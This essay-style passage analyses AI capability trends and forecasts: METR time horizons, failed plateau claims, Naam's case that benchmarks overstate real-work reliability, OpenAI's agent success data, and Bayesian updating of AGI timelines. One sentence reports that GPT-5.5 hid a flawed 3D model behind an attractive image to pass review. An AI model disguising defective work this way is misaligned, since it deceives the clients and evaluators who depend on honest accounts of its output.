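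The table shows how his probabilities changed for AI that can do all AI research and development without people.

| Full automation of AI research by | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2029 | 25% | about 15% |
| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

The nearer date moved more because he thought a series of steps had to come first. The first was for models to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. GPT-5's horizon at 80% was about 25 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 400 times longer, or between eight and nine doublings. At 170 days per doubling, that would take four years. Reaching month-long tasks by the start of 2028 would require a doubling time of 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. He then expected it to take more than a year before AI could do all research engineering, and perhaps 3 to 18 months more before it could do the rest of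 the research.

Greenblatt could lower his forecast without contradiction when progress was slightly ahead of trend, because part of his earlier 25% depended on progress far ahead of trend, which had not appeared. He also read the same data as evidence against the view that progress had begun to level off soon after GPT-4. When a commenter suggested that he was reacting too strongly to one model, he replied, in comments published by Redwood Research (2025), that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the release had only prompted him to write up the year. Others also moved toward longer timelines. *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, a September 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes its guest's timelines as modestly longer even though GPT-5 was on trend.

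Progress over the next six months was faster than he expected. The last column of the table extrapolates from GPT-5's horizon using his doubling time of 170 days. The first three rows use METR's original tasks, and the last two use the January 2026 tasks, on which GPT-5 has a horizon of about 3 hours.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | At 170 days per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | – |
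| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 29 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 3 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | about 6 h | 5 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | about 12 h | 6 h 18 min |

From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon measured by METR doubled about every 91 days, but in November 2025 progress briefly seemed to have slowed, as sceptics claimed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was only 18% longer than that of GPT-5, released 104 days earlier, which implies a doubling time of more than a year. Opus 4.5 came out five days later and ended the apparent slowdown, but METR didn't publish its result until 19 December, so for a month the chart's latest point still suggested a slowdown.

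That is slightly faster than the 96 days Greenblatt had thought unlikely, but he was referring to the horizon at 80% reliability. At that level, the horizon rose from 25 minutes for GPT-5 to a little over an hour for Opus 4.6, which gives a doubling time of roughly 130 days. The change of tasks probably makes this estimate too short. If Opus 4.6's true 50% horizon was near the bottom of METR's interval, at 5 hours, the pace was slower than Greenblatt had forecast, but the later results for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra make such a low horizon unlikely.

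METR's chart had not flattened in August 2025. Of the four explanations, reporting fits best, in that OpenAI had spread one large improvement over several releases and named only the last one GPT-5. The critics were right that GPT-5 was a modest step beyond o3, and Epoch AI's account of GPT-5's compute explains this well.

### What three failed claims are worth

The failure of all three plateau claims is only weak statistical evidence against the next one. Suppose each claim independently has a probability q of being right. The chance that three in a row fail is (1 − q)³, which is about 5% when q is 63%. At the usual 5% significance level, three failures therefore rule out only the possibility that such claims are right more than about 63% of the time.

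The failures of the three plateau claims weren't independent either, because much of the progress that refuted them came from a single discovery. Reasoning models ended the lull after GPT-4 and refuted the broad claim of late 2024, and further work on the same method sustained progress in the months after GPT-5. If the discovery had come two years later, as deep neural networks came late to speech recognition, critics would have been right for those two years.

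Everyone who announced before 2004 that clock speeds had stopped rising was wrong, and a list of their failed claims would have been longest just before the rise ended. A long list of failed claims shows that a trend has lasted, but not that the latest flat stretch has a similar cause to the earlier ones.

Each claim of a plateau began from something true, such as the year without a better model than GPT-4 or the poor value of GPT-4.5, and failed when people extended it to AI as a whole. Whether that extension is reasonable depends on whether another source of improvement is ready. Outsiders had little evidence of one in the autumn of 2023, but by November 2024 they could already pay to use one, because o1-preview had been on sale for two months.

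## Test scores and measures of real work in 2026

In 2026 the best test scores kept rising, while a data series on real tasks that OpenAI's researchers had given to AI agents looked flat for months. Anyone looking for the underlying trend had to decide whether the two measured the same thing and which to follow.

### Naam's argument

The work series comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Later that month, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam pointed out that agents succeeded without human help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated that their 80% time horizon was roughly 15 minutes for January to July as a whole, and about the same for July alone.

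OpenAI's internal figure of about 15 minutes is very short compared with test results. METR had estimated an 80% horizon of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam extrapolated about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol from its ECI score, which is 16 times OpenAI's figure. *AI 2027* had forecast about 11 hours for July, or 44 times OpenAI's figure. Naam acknowledged that the figures were not directly comparable, but he thought the gap was far too large to explain comfortably by differences between the tasks.

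In November Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, added figures from Google and larger ratios.

| Source of the longer 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's horizon | Multiple of Google's horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECI scores, matched to the models in the company data | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |
| ECI scores, best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row uses a test horizon of 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam attributes the gap to tests favouring clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messy. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

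The horizon on tests can be much longer than the horizon on real work even if both grow at the same rate. If the horizon on real work were always one-fortieth of the horizon on tests, and both doubled every 3.6 months, real work would reach today's test level in about 19 months. A ratio of 33 or 41 is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown. But if the horizon on real work stayed at 15 minutes while test horizons doubled, that would be serious evidence that the tests are a poor guide to real work.

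The ratios are weaker evidence that it stayed there than they appear. OpenAI reports that when tasks are grouped by length, success rates generally rose in several groups between January and July. Agent use was also growing fast, so recent months may carry most of the weight in any average for the period. If the number of tasks had doubled every month, about half of them would have come from July, and July would resemble the average even if agents were improving.

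### How Naam turns ECI scores into hours

Naam uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. For two models A and B,

horizon of A = horizon of B × 2^((ECI of A − ECI of B)/5)

The answer depends on the reference model. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. Using it as the reference gives horizons of 1.9 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol (ECI 161.1) and 3.8 hours for GPT-6 Astra (ECI 166), whereas Naam's September figures are about 4 and 11 hours. His November reconstruction gives 26.7 hours for 1 September, two days before Astra's release.

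The five-point rule is also approximate. Astra scores 16 points higher than GPT-5, which implies a horizon 9 times as long at five points per doubling, 16 times as long at four points and about 6 times as long at six. An error of three points in one model's score, about as large as Epoch AI's intervals allow, changes its estimated horizon by a factor of 1.5.

In an addendum, Naam addresses an objection that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. His case holds without the ECI, because METR got its three-hour figure for Mythos Preview by running the model on tasks, and three hours is still 12 times 15 minutes.

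But large ratios are common when the kind of task changes. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because the models process images poorly. It also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A 33-fold or 41-fold gap between software tests and work inside a company does not exceed the range for visual computer use.

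The two sides may also be estimating times for different kinds of worker. METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as taking two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and less for someone who already knows the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for a researcher who knows the code, that difference alone would reduce Naam's ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. OpenAI describes its figure only as the estimated time a human would take, so the size of the correction is unknown.

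### A flat 80% horizon and a doubled success rate

On 18 November OpenAI published newer figures, which show a clear rise. According to its *Research acceleration* update, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The 80% horizon can hardly move despite these gains. Results at other task lengths can improve a good deal without shifting that point on the curve, and poor results at those lengths can lower it. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. It had failed all of the few tasks lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

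OpenAI's four percentages are enough for a rough calculation. Place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. In March the log-odds of success were −1.21 for the shorter group and −1.90 for the longer one, so they fell by 0.69 when task length doubled. In October they were −0.16 and −0.62, a fall of 0.46. Extending a straight line through each pair of points gives these horizons:

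| Required success rate | March | October | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 3 hours 23 minutes | 18 hours | 5.3 times |

Agents improved most on long tasks, which made the curve shallower. A shallower curve can rise for long tasks while barely moving for short ones. On these lines, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, fairly close to the 3.6 months reported for METR's new suite, while the 80% horizon would take a year and a half to double. Both lines predict about 87% success on tasks of seven or eight minutes, close to the 86% that Naam quotes for tasks under 15 minutes.

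The 80% row is still an extrapolation to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the data. If the October figures had been 47% and 34% instead of 46% and 35%, the 80% horizon would be 25 minutes; with 45% and 36%, it would be 9 minutes. In either case, the 50% horizon would stay within about 15 minutes of the value in the table. OpenAI's long-task figures therefore can't show that the 80% horizon was flat, but they do show that a flat 80% horizon would not mean agents had stopped improving.

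The relevant row depends on how the agent is used. An agent left unattended for a long chain of steps needs to be highly reliable, and Naam is right that a short 80% horizon is a serious obstacle to this use. A researcher who can easily check the result may gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time.

### Changes in what people hand over

Even the doubled success rate is an imperfect measure of improvement, because staff choose the tasks and will give agents harder work as their trust grows. Suppose agents succeed on 85% of routine short tasks and 40% of difficult ones, and a tenth of the tasks are difficult. Their overall success rate is 80.5%. If they improve to 95% and 60% while the difficult share grows to 40%, the overall rate is 81%, so the chart barely changes despite large gains on both kinds of task.

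Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this problem, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, as OpenAI's success rates by kind of work show. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with those in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

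| Kind of work | Success without human help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

The mix can also shift towards easier work. OpenAI's September post shows notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates. If their share of all tasks rose from 20% to 40%, and success rates stayed at 75% on those tasks and 35% on the rest, the overall rate would climb from 43% to 51% without any improvement in the agents. According to the Russian report, OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The direction of the net effect is unknown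 because the company has not published success rates for a constant mix of tasks.

Working habits also affect the figures. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running 16 or more. A researcher supervising 16 agents has less time to step in, so some tasks that would once have counted as assisted successes may now count as unassisted successes or as failures. This matters most for long tasks, because over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data needed at least one intervention.

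### Tasks nobody could do

Some tasks are impossible because the request contradicts itself or the data no longer exist. Naam lists such tasks among the objections in his addendum. They have a large effect when the required success rate is 80%, because a few percentage points make up most of the permitted failures.

The table assumes a 50% horizon of four hours on possible tasks, an 80% horizon one-fifth as long, and the same share of impossible tasks at every length.

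| Impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours 5 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 15% | 2 hours 39 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 19% | 2 hours 18 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of Naam's ratio, especially since test makers try to remove such tasks.

Impossible tasks do not explain a flat line so easily. If their share stays at 15%, every horizon in that row still doubles whenever the agents' ability on possible tasks doubles. The share has to grow to hide a doubling, and in this example a rise from 10% to 15% would be more than enough. The share could grow if people began giving agents vaguer requests. Naam's critics would need to show that it did grow, because a constant share does not weaken his point about slow growth.

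### Success by estimate

Nobody timed a person on each of OpenAI's tasks, and no independent expert checked each result. The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish. Suppose it had left out 30 of every 100 tasks and found success in 46% of the other 70. The true success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on how many of the 30 succeeded.

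Errors in the estimated task lengths cause a subtler distortion. Some tasks labelled as ten minutes would take a person an hour, which lowers the success rate in the shortest group, while some labelled as four hours would take only one, which raises the success rate among long tasks. The measured curve of success against task length is therefore too shallow, which lowers the 80% horizon even if the classifier's estimates are right on average.

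AI judges can also score work too high. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, such as floor plans or animations, at least as well as a paid professional. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index's makers tried replacing their human evaluators with AI. The AI evaluators ranked the models correctly, but their score for Claude Opus 4.8 was about two and a half times too high and their score for GPT-5.5 almost three times. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had covered up a flawed 3D model with an attractive image, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model. Code is usually easier to check than a building design, so OpenAI's error may be smaller.

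The index, which uses human evaluators, is a useful check on Naam's argument because its 240 projects are fixed, so the work can't get harder as agents improve. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months. Evaluators had graded only 218 projects for the leader, Claude Fable 5, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others. That success rate is poor by a paying client's standard, as Naam would expect, but it has grown rapidly. Better software around the models may account for part of the rise.

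The remaining objection Naam lists is that Anthropic might simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR did find that progress inside Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, as thezvi discusses, but it measured this with an index of test scores, which can't be used to judge how well tests reflect real work. Anthropic's chart of its research, which Naam cites in his September post, showed Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks and completing none autonomously. Naam's complaint that Anthropic publishes too little for outsiders to judge is fair, but it also means that his evidence of short horizons comes from two companies, one of which only recently began to publish such data.

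### Tasks that call for judgment

Models may improve at a different pace on work that is hard to score automatically, and METR tried to measure some of this work. Alongside the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score the designs. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which drew on MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

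A count of useful evaluations would have stayed flat at zero. The staff nevertheless rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This is the opposite of a ceiling, because when work must be good enough to use before it counts, it can improve greatly below that threshold without changing the count. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, and two ratings a year apart are too few to fit a trend.

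The two readings differ mainly on whether models will improve at judgment as they have at checkable work. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI research is surprisingly similar to mathematics, where persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas took models from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous problems within three years. OpenAI's chief scientist expects something comparable. He said many rapid advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, because people had often overlooked simple ideas for years.

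Mathematics is an imperfect comparison for research judgment because a computer can check a formal proof, while a research direction may take months and a great deal of computing power to test. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and think people are better than the models at choosing which ideas to pursue. One pretraining researcher doubted that this advantage would last long. Progress in mathematics shows that sudden improvement is possible, but METR's results give little reason to assume that it has already begun in research judgment.

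### More code, fewer extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap between activity and results in ordinary software development, where AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A chart of coding activity would therefore show a much larger effect from the same tools than a chart of releases.

Both numbers can be right without any failure of the AI. If coding takes a share s of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, then

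releases per unit of time, relative to before = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 36%. Design, testing, review and decisions about what to build would make up the other 64% or so. Even if coding then became instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56% over the original level. OpenAI expects the same effect in research, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up a growing share of people's effort.

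The extra code may also be worth less. If people write more because it takes less effort, or split their work into smaller pieces, activity will rise faster than useful output. The 180% is also an upper figure, so the calculation shows only that a modest share of coding could produce the gap. A slow rise in releases is good evidence that AI has so far had a limited effect on finished products, but weak evidence that the models are improving slowly.

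### Data that would decide between the two readings

The most useful experiment would test both months' agents on the same real tasks. OpenAI could save several hundred tasks from October, with the code and data as they were, and run March's agents on them. If those agents solved 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, the same as in March, the whole rise to 46% would come from better agents. If they solved 35%, about half the rise would come from easier tasks. If they solved only 15%, the published figures would understate the improvement. With 400 tasks, the standard error of each rate is at most 2.5 points, small enough to tell these cases apart.

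Settling the dispute over the 15-minute figure requires data on short tasks. If the 80% horizon doubled, success on 15-minute tasks would rise from 80% to about 87%, and a thousand tasks from each period would be enough to detect that change. The company would have to publish each month's full curve of success rate against task length, along with the number of tasks and the share it excluded as uncertain. People who know the project could then attempt a random sample of the failed tasks to find out how many were impossible.

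To make the comparison with METR fair, someone could time both newcomers and experienced staff on some of the same tasks. Experts could also grade a sample of results without knowing which model or person produced them. If success on the fixed short tasks still barely moved while test horizons doubled several times, Naam would be right that the tests are misleading about growth in reliable, unsupervised work. If success rose at about the pace of the tests, his flat line would have come from changing tasks and rough estimates, even if the horizon on real work remained many times shorter.

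## How much a flat stretch should change a forecast

Forecasters rarely have the experiments that would settle whether a flat stretch reflects a real slowdown, so they must revise their forecasts using the evidence available. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. The forecaster multiplies the probability of each explanation before the flat stretch (its prior) by the chance of such a stretch if that explanation is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

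### Six months without a record

Suppose the ECI goes 182 days without a record, when records had come 52 days apart on average. If records still arrive at random at the old rate, the chance of a gap this long is exp(−182/52), or about 3%. If they arrive half as often, it is 17%. If progress has stopped, or if a ceiling or withheld models hide further progress, a flat line is certain. The priors in the table are illustrative.

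| Explanation | Prior | Chance of six flat months | Prior × chance | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady trend, long gap by chance | 80% | 3% | 2.4% | 17% |
| Records half as frequent | 10% | 17% | 1.7% | 12% |
| Progress has stopped | 2% | 100% | 2.0% | 14% |
| Progress continues but is hidden | 8% | 100% | 8.0% | 57% |

The steady trend goes from being the most likely explanation to having a one-in-six chance, but most of the lost probability goes to hidden progress. The probability of a slowdown or a halt rises from 12% to 26%. If the old pace counts as 100%, a halved rate as 50% and a halt as zero, the expected pace of progress falls from 93% to 80%. Six flat months should therefore change this forecaster's view of the chart much more than their forecast of AI progress.

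That conclusion depends heavily on the priors, as the next table shows. The last row keeps the original priors but uses the four-stage model, in which records come at more regular intervals.

| Assumptions | Steady | Halved | Stopped | Hidden | Expected pace, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 17% | 12% | 14% | 57% | 93%, 80% |
| Prior of 2% for hidden, 86% for steady | 31% | 21% | 24% | 24% | 93%, 66% |
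| Priors for stopped and hidden swapped | 17% | 12% | 57% | 14% | 87%, 37% |
| Priors of 95%, 3%, 0.5% and 1.5% | 53% | 10% | 9% | 28% | 98%, 86% |
| Regular records | 0.3% | 8% | 18% | 74% | 93%, 78% |

Two people can therefore look at the same flat line and reasonably make different forecasts. Someone who began by thinking hidden progress four times as likely as a halt would expect 80% of the old pace, while someone who began by thinking the reverse would expect 37%. They should argue about those priors, using facts such as how many hard tasks remain on the tests and how long companies usually hold models back.

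A flat stretch can also make a forecast less certain without moving its central date much. If a milestone is a year away at the old pace, the original priors still give a 74% chance that progress continues at that pace after the six flat months. The median date therefore hardly moves, but the chance that the milestone never arrives rises from 2% to 14%. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, made a similar point when a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow its forecast. The group replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty may grow if the expected date moves later, because it spreads over more years.

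### Telling a halt from hidden progress

More flat data doesn't help a forecaster tell a halt from hidden progress, because the line is certain to be flat in either case. If hidden progress was four times as likely as a halt at the start, it is still four times as likely after two flat years. To tell them apart, the forecaster needs a measurement whose expected result depends on whether progress has stopped.

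If the suspected cause is a ceiling, the best check is to run a harder test on models released before and during the flat stretch. Suppose the 8% prior for hidden progress consists of 5% for a ceiling and 3% for withheld models. Suppose also that the harder test has a 90% chance of showing a clear gain if a ceiling caused the flat stretch, and a 5% chance of falsely showing one otherwise.

| Explanation | After six flat months | If the harder test shows a gain | If it shows none |
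| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady trend | 17% | 2% | 25% |
| Records half as frequent | 12% | 2% | 18% |
| Progress has stopped | 14% | 2% | 21% |
| Ceiling | 35% | 91% | 5% |
| Withheld models | 21% | 3% | 31% |

Finding a gain nearly settles the matter. If the test finds none, the ceiling is no longer a serious candidate, but withheld models remain slightly more likely than a halt, because tests of public models can't detect the ones a company has withheld. Only someone with access to unreleased models can compare those two explanations directly, as METR did at Anthropic. If such an inspector would miss better models 10% of the time when they existed, and would correctly report that there were none 95% of the time, a negative report would change the odds from 3 to 2 in favour of withholding to about 6 to 1 against.

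Outsiders without access have to wait for the next record and look at its size. If six months of progress was withheld, the record should jump by about seven ECI points. If progress halted and has only just resumed, the record should rise by the ordinary amount, about two points. One release can give no more than a hint, because single scores are too imprecise.

### Damped trends

Statisticians have a standard way to forecast a trend that may not last. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie proposed letting each future step of a trend be a fixed fraction φ of the one before. If the latest step is b, then

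forecast after k steps = current level + b × (φ + φ² + … + φᵏ)

With φ = 1, the forecast is a straight line. With φ = 0.9, it rises by 0.9b in the first period, 0.81b in the second, and so on. The forecast keeps rising, but the total rise never exceeds 9b, because the multipliers of b sum to φ/(1 − φ) = 9.

The same numbers come out if growth continues at full speed but has a 10% chance of ending permanently before each step. The first step then happens with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.81, and on average nine steps of growth remain. A damped curve can therefore be an average over many possible futures, in most of which the line rises at a constant rate and then goes flat, rather than a prediction of gradual slowing.

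Damped trends have done well in the forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis has organised since the 1980s, in which many methods forecast the same series. They beat straight-line extrapolation in the third competition, with 3,003 series, and again in the fourth, in 2018, with 100,000. In the fourth, the average error was 13.8% for the straight-line method, 12.7% for the damped one and 13.1% for a method that assumed no trend. On average, then, ignoring the trend was more accurate than extending it in full.

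Most of those series came from business, finance, economics and demography, and the competitors forecast yearly series only six years ahead. Within that time, competition and a limited number of customers slow a company's sales growth. The falling costs that Farmer and Lafond studied often lasted for decades. A 1980 forecast of solar module prices that started from a fall of 10% a year and used a yearly φ of 0.9 would never have dropped below 39% of the 1980 price. Steady 10% falls would have brought the price to 3% of that level after 33 years. Technologies with famous long trends are a biased sample, though, because people tend to forget the ones that stalled after five years.

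When growth is exponential, the method has to use the logarithm of the quantity, or even the undamped forecast will fall behind at once. Interpreting φ also requires knowing the length of a step. The table starts from a time horizon of 12 hours that doubles every four months.

| φ = 0.9 for every | After one year | After two years | Eventual limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (no damping) | 96 hours | 768 hours | none |
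| Year | 78 hours | 420 hours | 27 more doublings |
| Four months | 65 hours | 223 hours | about 6,100 hours |
| Month | 37 hours | 50 hours | 57 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached roughly a work week seven months later. For that later date, the undamped line gives 40 hours, compared with 37 under yearly damping, 34 under four-monthly damping and 27 under monthly damping. The result counts somewhat against monthly damping, but METR's measurements are too rough to choose among the other three, whose forecasts differ by more than a factor of three after two years. The evidence for damping has to come from outside the chart, as it does for the limit of an S-curve.

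### How AI forecasters revised their dates

The AI Futures Project has published the changes in its forecasts in unusual detail. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave for artificial general intelligence. They define this as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

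| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo first revised his forecast because of an argument about the size of the gap between good benchmark scores and useful work, and he thought the disappointing pretraining results had made him more receptive to it. In August 2025 he largely agreed with Greenblatt's update after GPT-5. In July, Lifland moved his forecast to a later date because of corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. A rebuilt model then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much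 of that difference to an assumption that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

The METR horizon kept doubling in 2025, and the forecasters became more pessimistic mostly about what that doubling meant. None of their reasons was a flat line on a chart of AI capabilities.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder (the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than give up AI for coding) moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the changes mainly to new METR results. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

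Small changes like these have large effects over a long extrapolation. Going from an 80% horizon of one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, or 60 months at the old rate and 44 at the new one. The easier requirement shortens the time by about another six months. Kokotajlo's date moved somewhat less than those figures suggest, partly because in the group's model progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

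In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that the forecasts had changed only slightly by August. Their preferred method no longer used time horizons and instead extrapolated uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, assuming that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, thought an automated coder would require 20, and assumed a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.2, which is near the top of the range in a METR study that METR thinks was biased downwards, the date would be a year later.

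Kokotajlo gained some confidence because methods based on uplift, company revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the choices may have favoured existing views.

The group also updates its forecasts by grading its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, an event that *AI 2027* placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months and arrive around December 2027. A later addition to the post raised the estimate to 75%. With this method, forecasters can account for a slow year without deciding whether any single chart has gone flat, but they have to assume that progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace.

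### The November revision

Five days after METR reported on Anthropic, the group moved its forecast much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected an AI that could replace all human researchers at an AI company to arrive sometime in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

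METR's report was the largest single reason. The forecasters took it to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The same assumption about early speed-ups had lengthened their forecast 11 months earlier. When a model assigns an observation such a low probability, Bayes' rule calls for a large shift towards competing models.

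How much a forecast should shift also depends on how reliable the observation is. Suppose someone gives the old model an 80% chance of being right and a faster model 20%, and a speed-up of 1.7 or more has a 40% chance under the faster model. If METR's figure were certain, the old model's probability would fall to 29%. If an investigation would report such a speed-up 70% of the time when it was real and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the probability would fall only to 69%. Given how wide METR's own range is, the second calculation is closer to the real situation. The people who changed their forecasts most had other evidence too, but readers who relied mainly on the report had reason to change theirs less.

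Many people in AI safety shortened their timelines that month. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small, closely connected community and quotes a sceptic who thought METR's published report was "missing too much". The people who shortened their timelines were reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little to the evidence in it. thezvi thought they had updated in the right direction but that many were "fixing their failure to update previously", since the AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months. He put the probability of full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

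In the same month, Naam argued from the company data on real work that forecasters should instead shift towards slower progress. Both views can be right, so a forecaster has to decide whether the milestone in question requires fast progress on checkable tasks or agents that work reliably unattended.

### Cotra's forecast and two surveys

Short-term forecasts show sooner whether a revision was too large. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. The record was then just under five hours, and extrapolating the long-run trend to the end of the year gave a little under 20.

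Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. That was only half her median forecast, but more than ten months remained. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on 5 March, she guessed that agents would exceed 100 hours by December if anyone could measure it.

Much of that revision came from accepting a steeper slope as well as a higher starting point. Raising only the starting point, to 12 hours in early February, and keeping the old doubling time of 207 days gives about 36 hours at the end of December, which is inside her original range. Also shortening the doubling time to 110 days gives about 95 hours.

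Her January range has held up fairly well so far. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week is close to the upper end, though METR measured it with a newer set of tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be around 85 hours by the end of the year, so the March guess could also be nearly right.

Some groups of forecasters have overestimated AI progress and others have underestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters had expected more progress in 2025 than occurred, but argued that as a group they shouldn't change their views much because of it. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Epoch AI points out that people may expect slow progress towards human-level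 AI because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly or because they think high scores will mean little. If scores are high, only people who expected them to rise slowly need to change their forecasts.

### When the forecast line is flat

A chart of forecasts can also go flat. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was July 2032 in a copy of the page from August 2025, June 2033 in one from November 2025, and October 2032 in one from July 2026. Over those 11 months of rapid progress, the median moved a net three months later.

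A flat line is what a good forecast should look like on average. A probability today ought to equal the average of the probabilities that the forecaster may hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is:

pₜ = E[pₜ₊₁]

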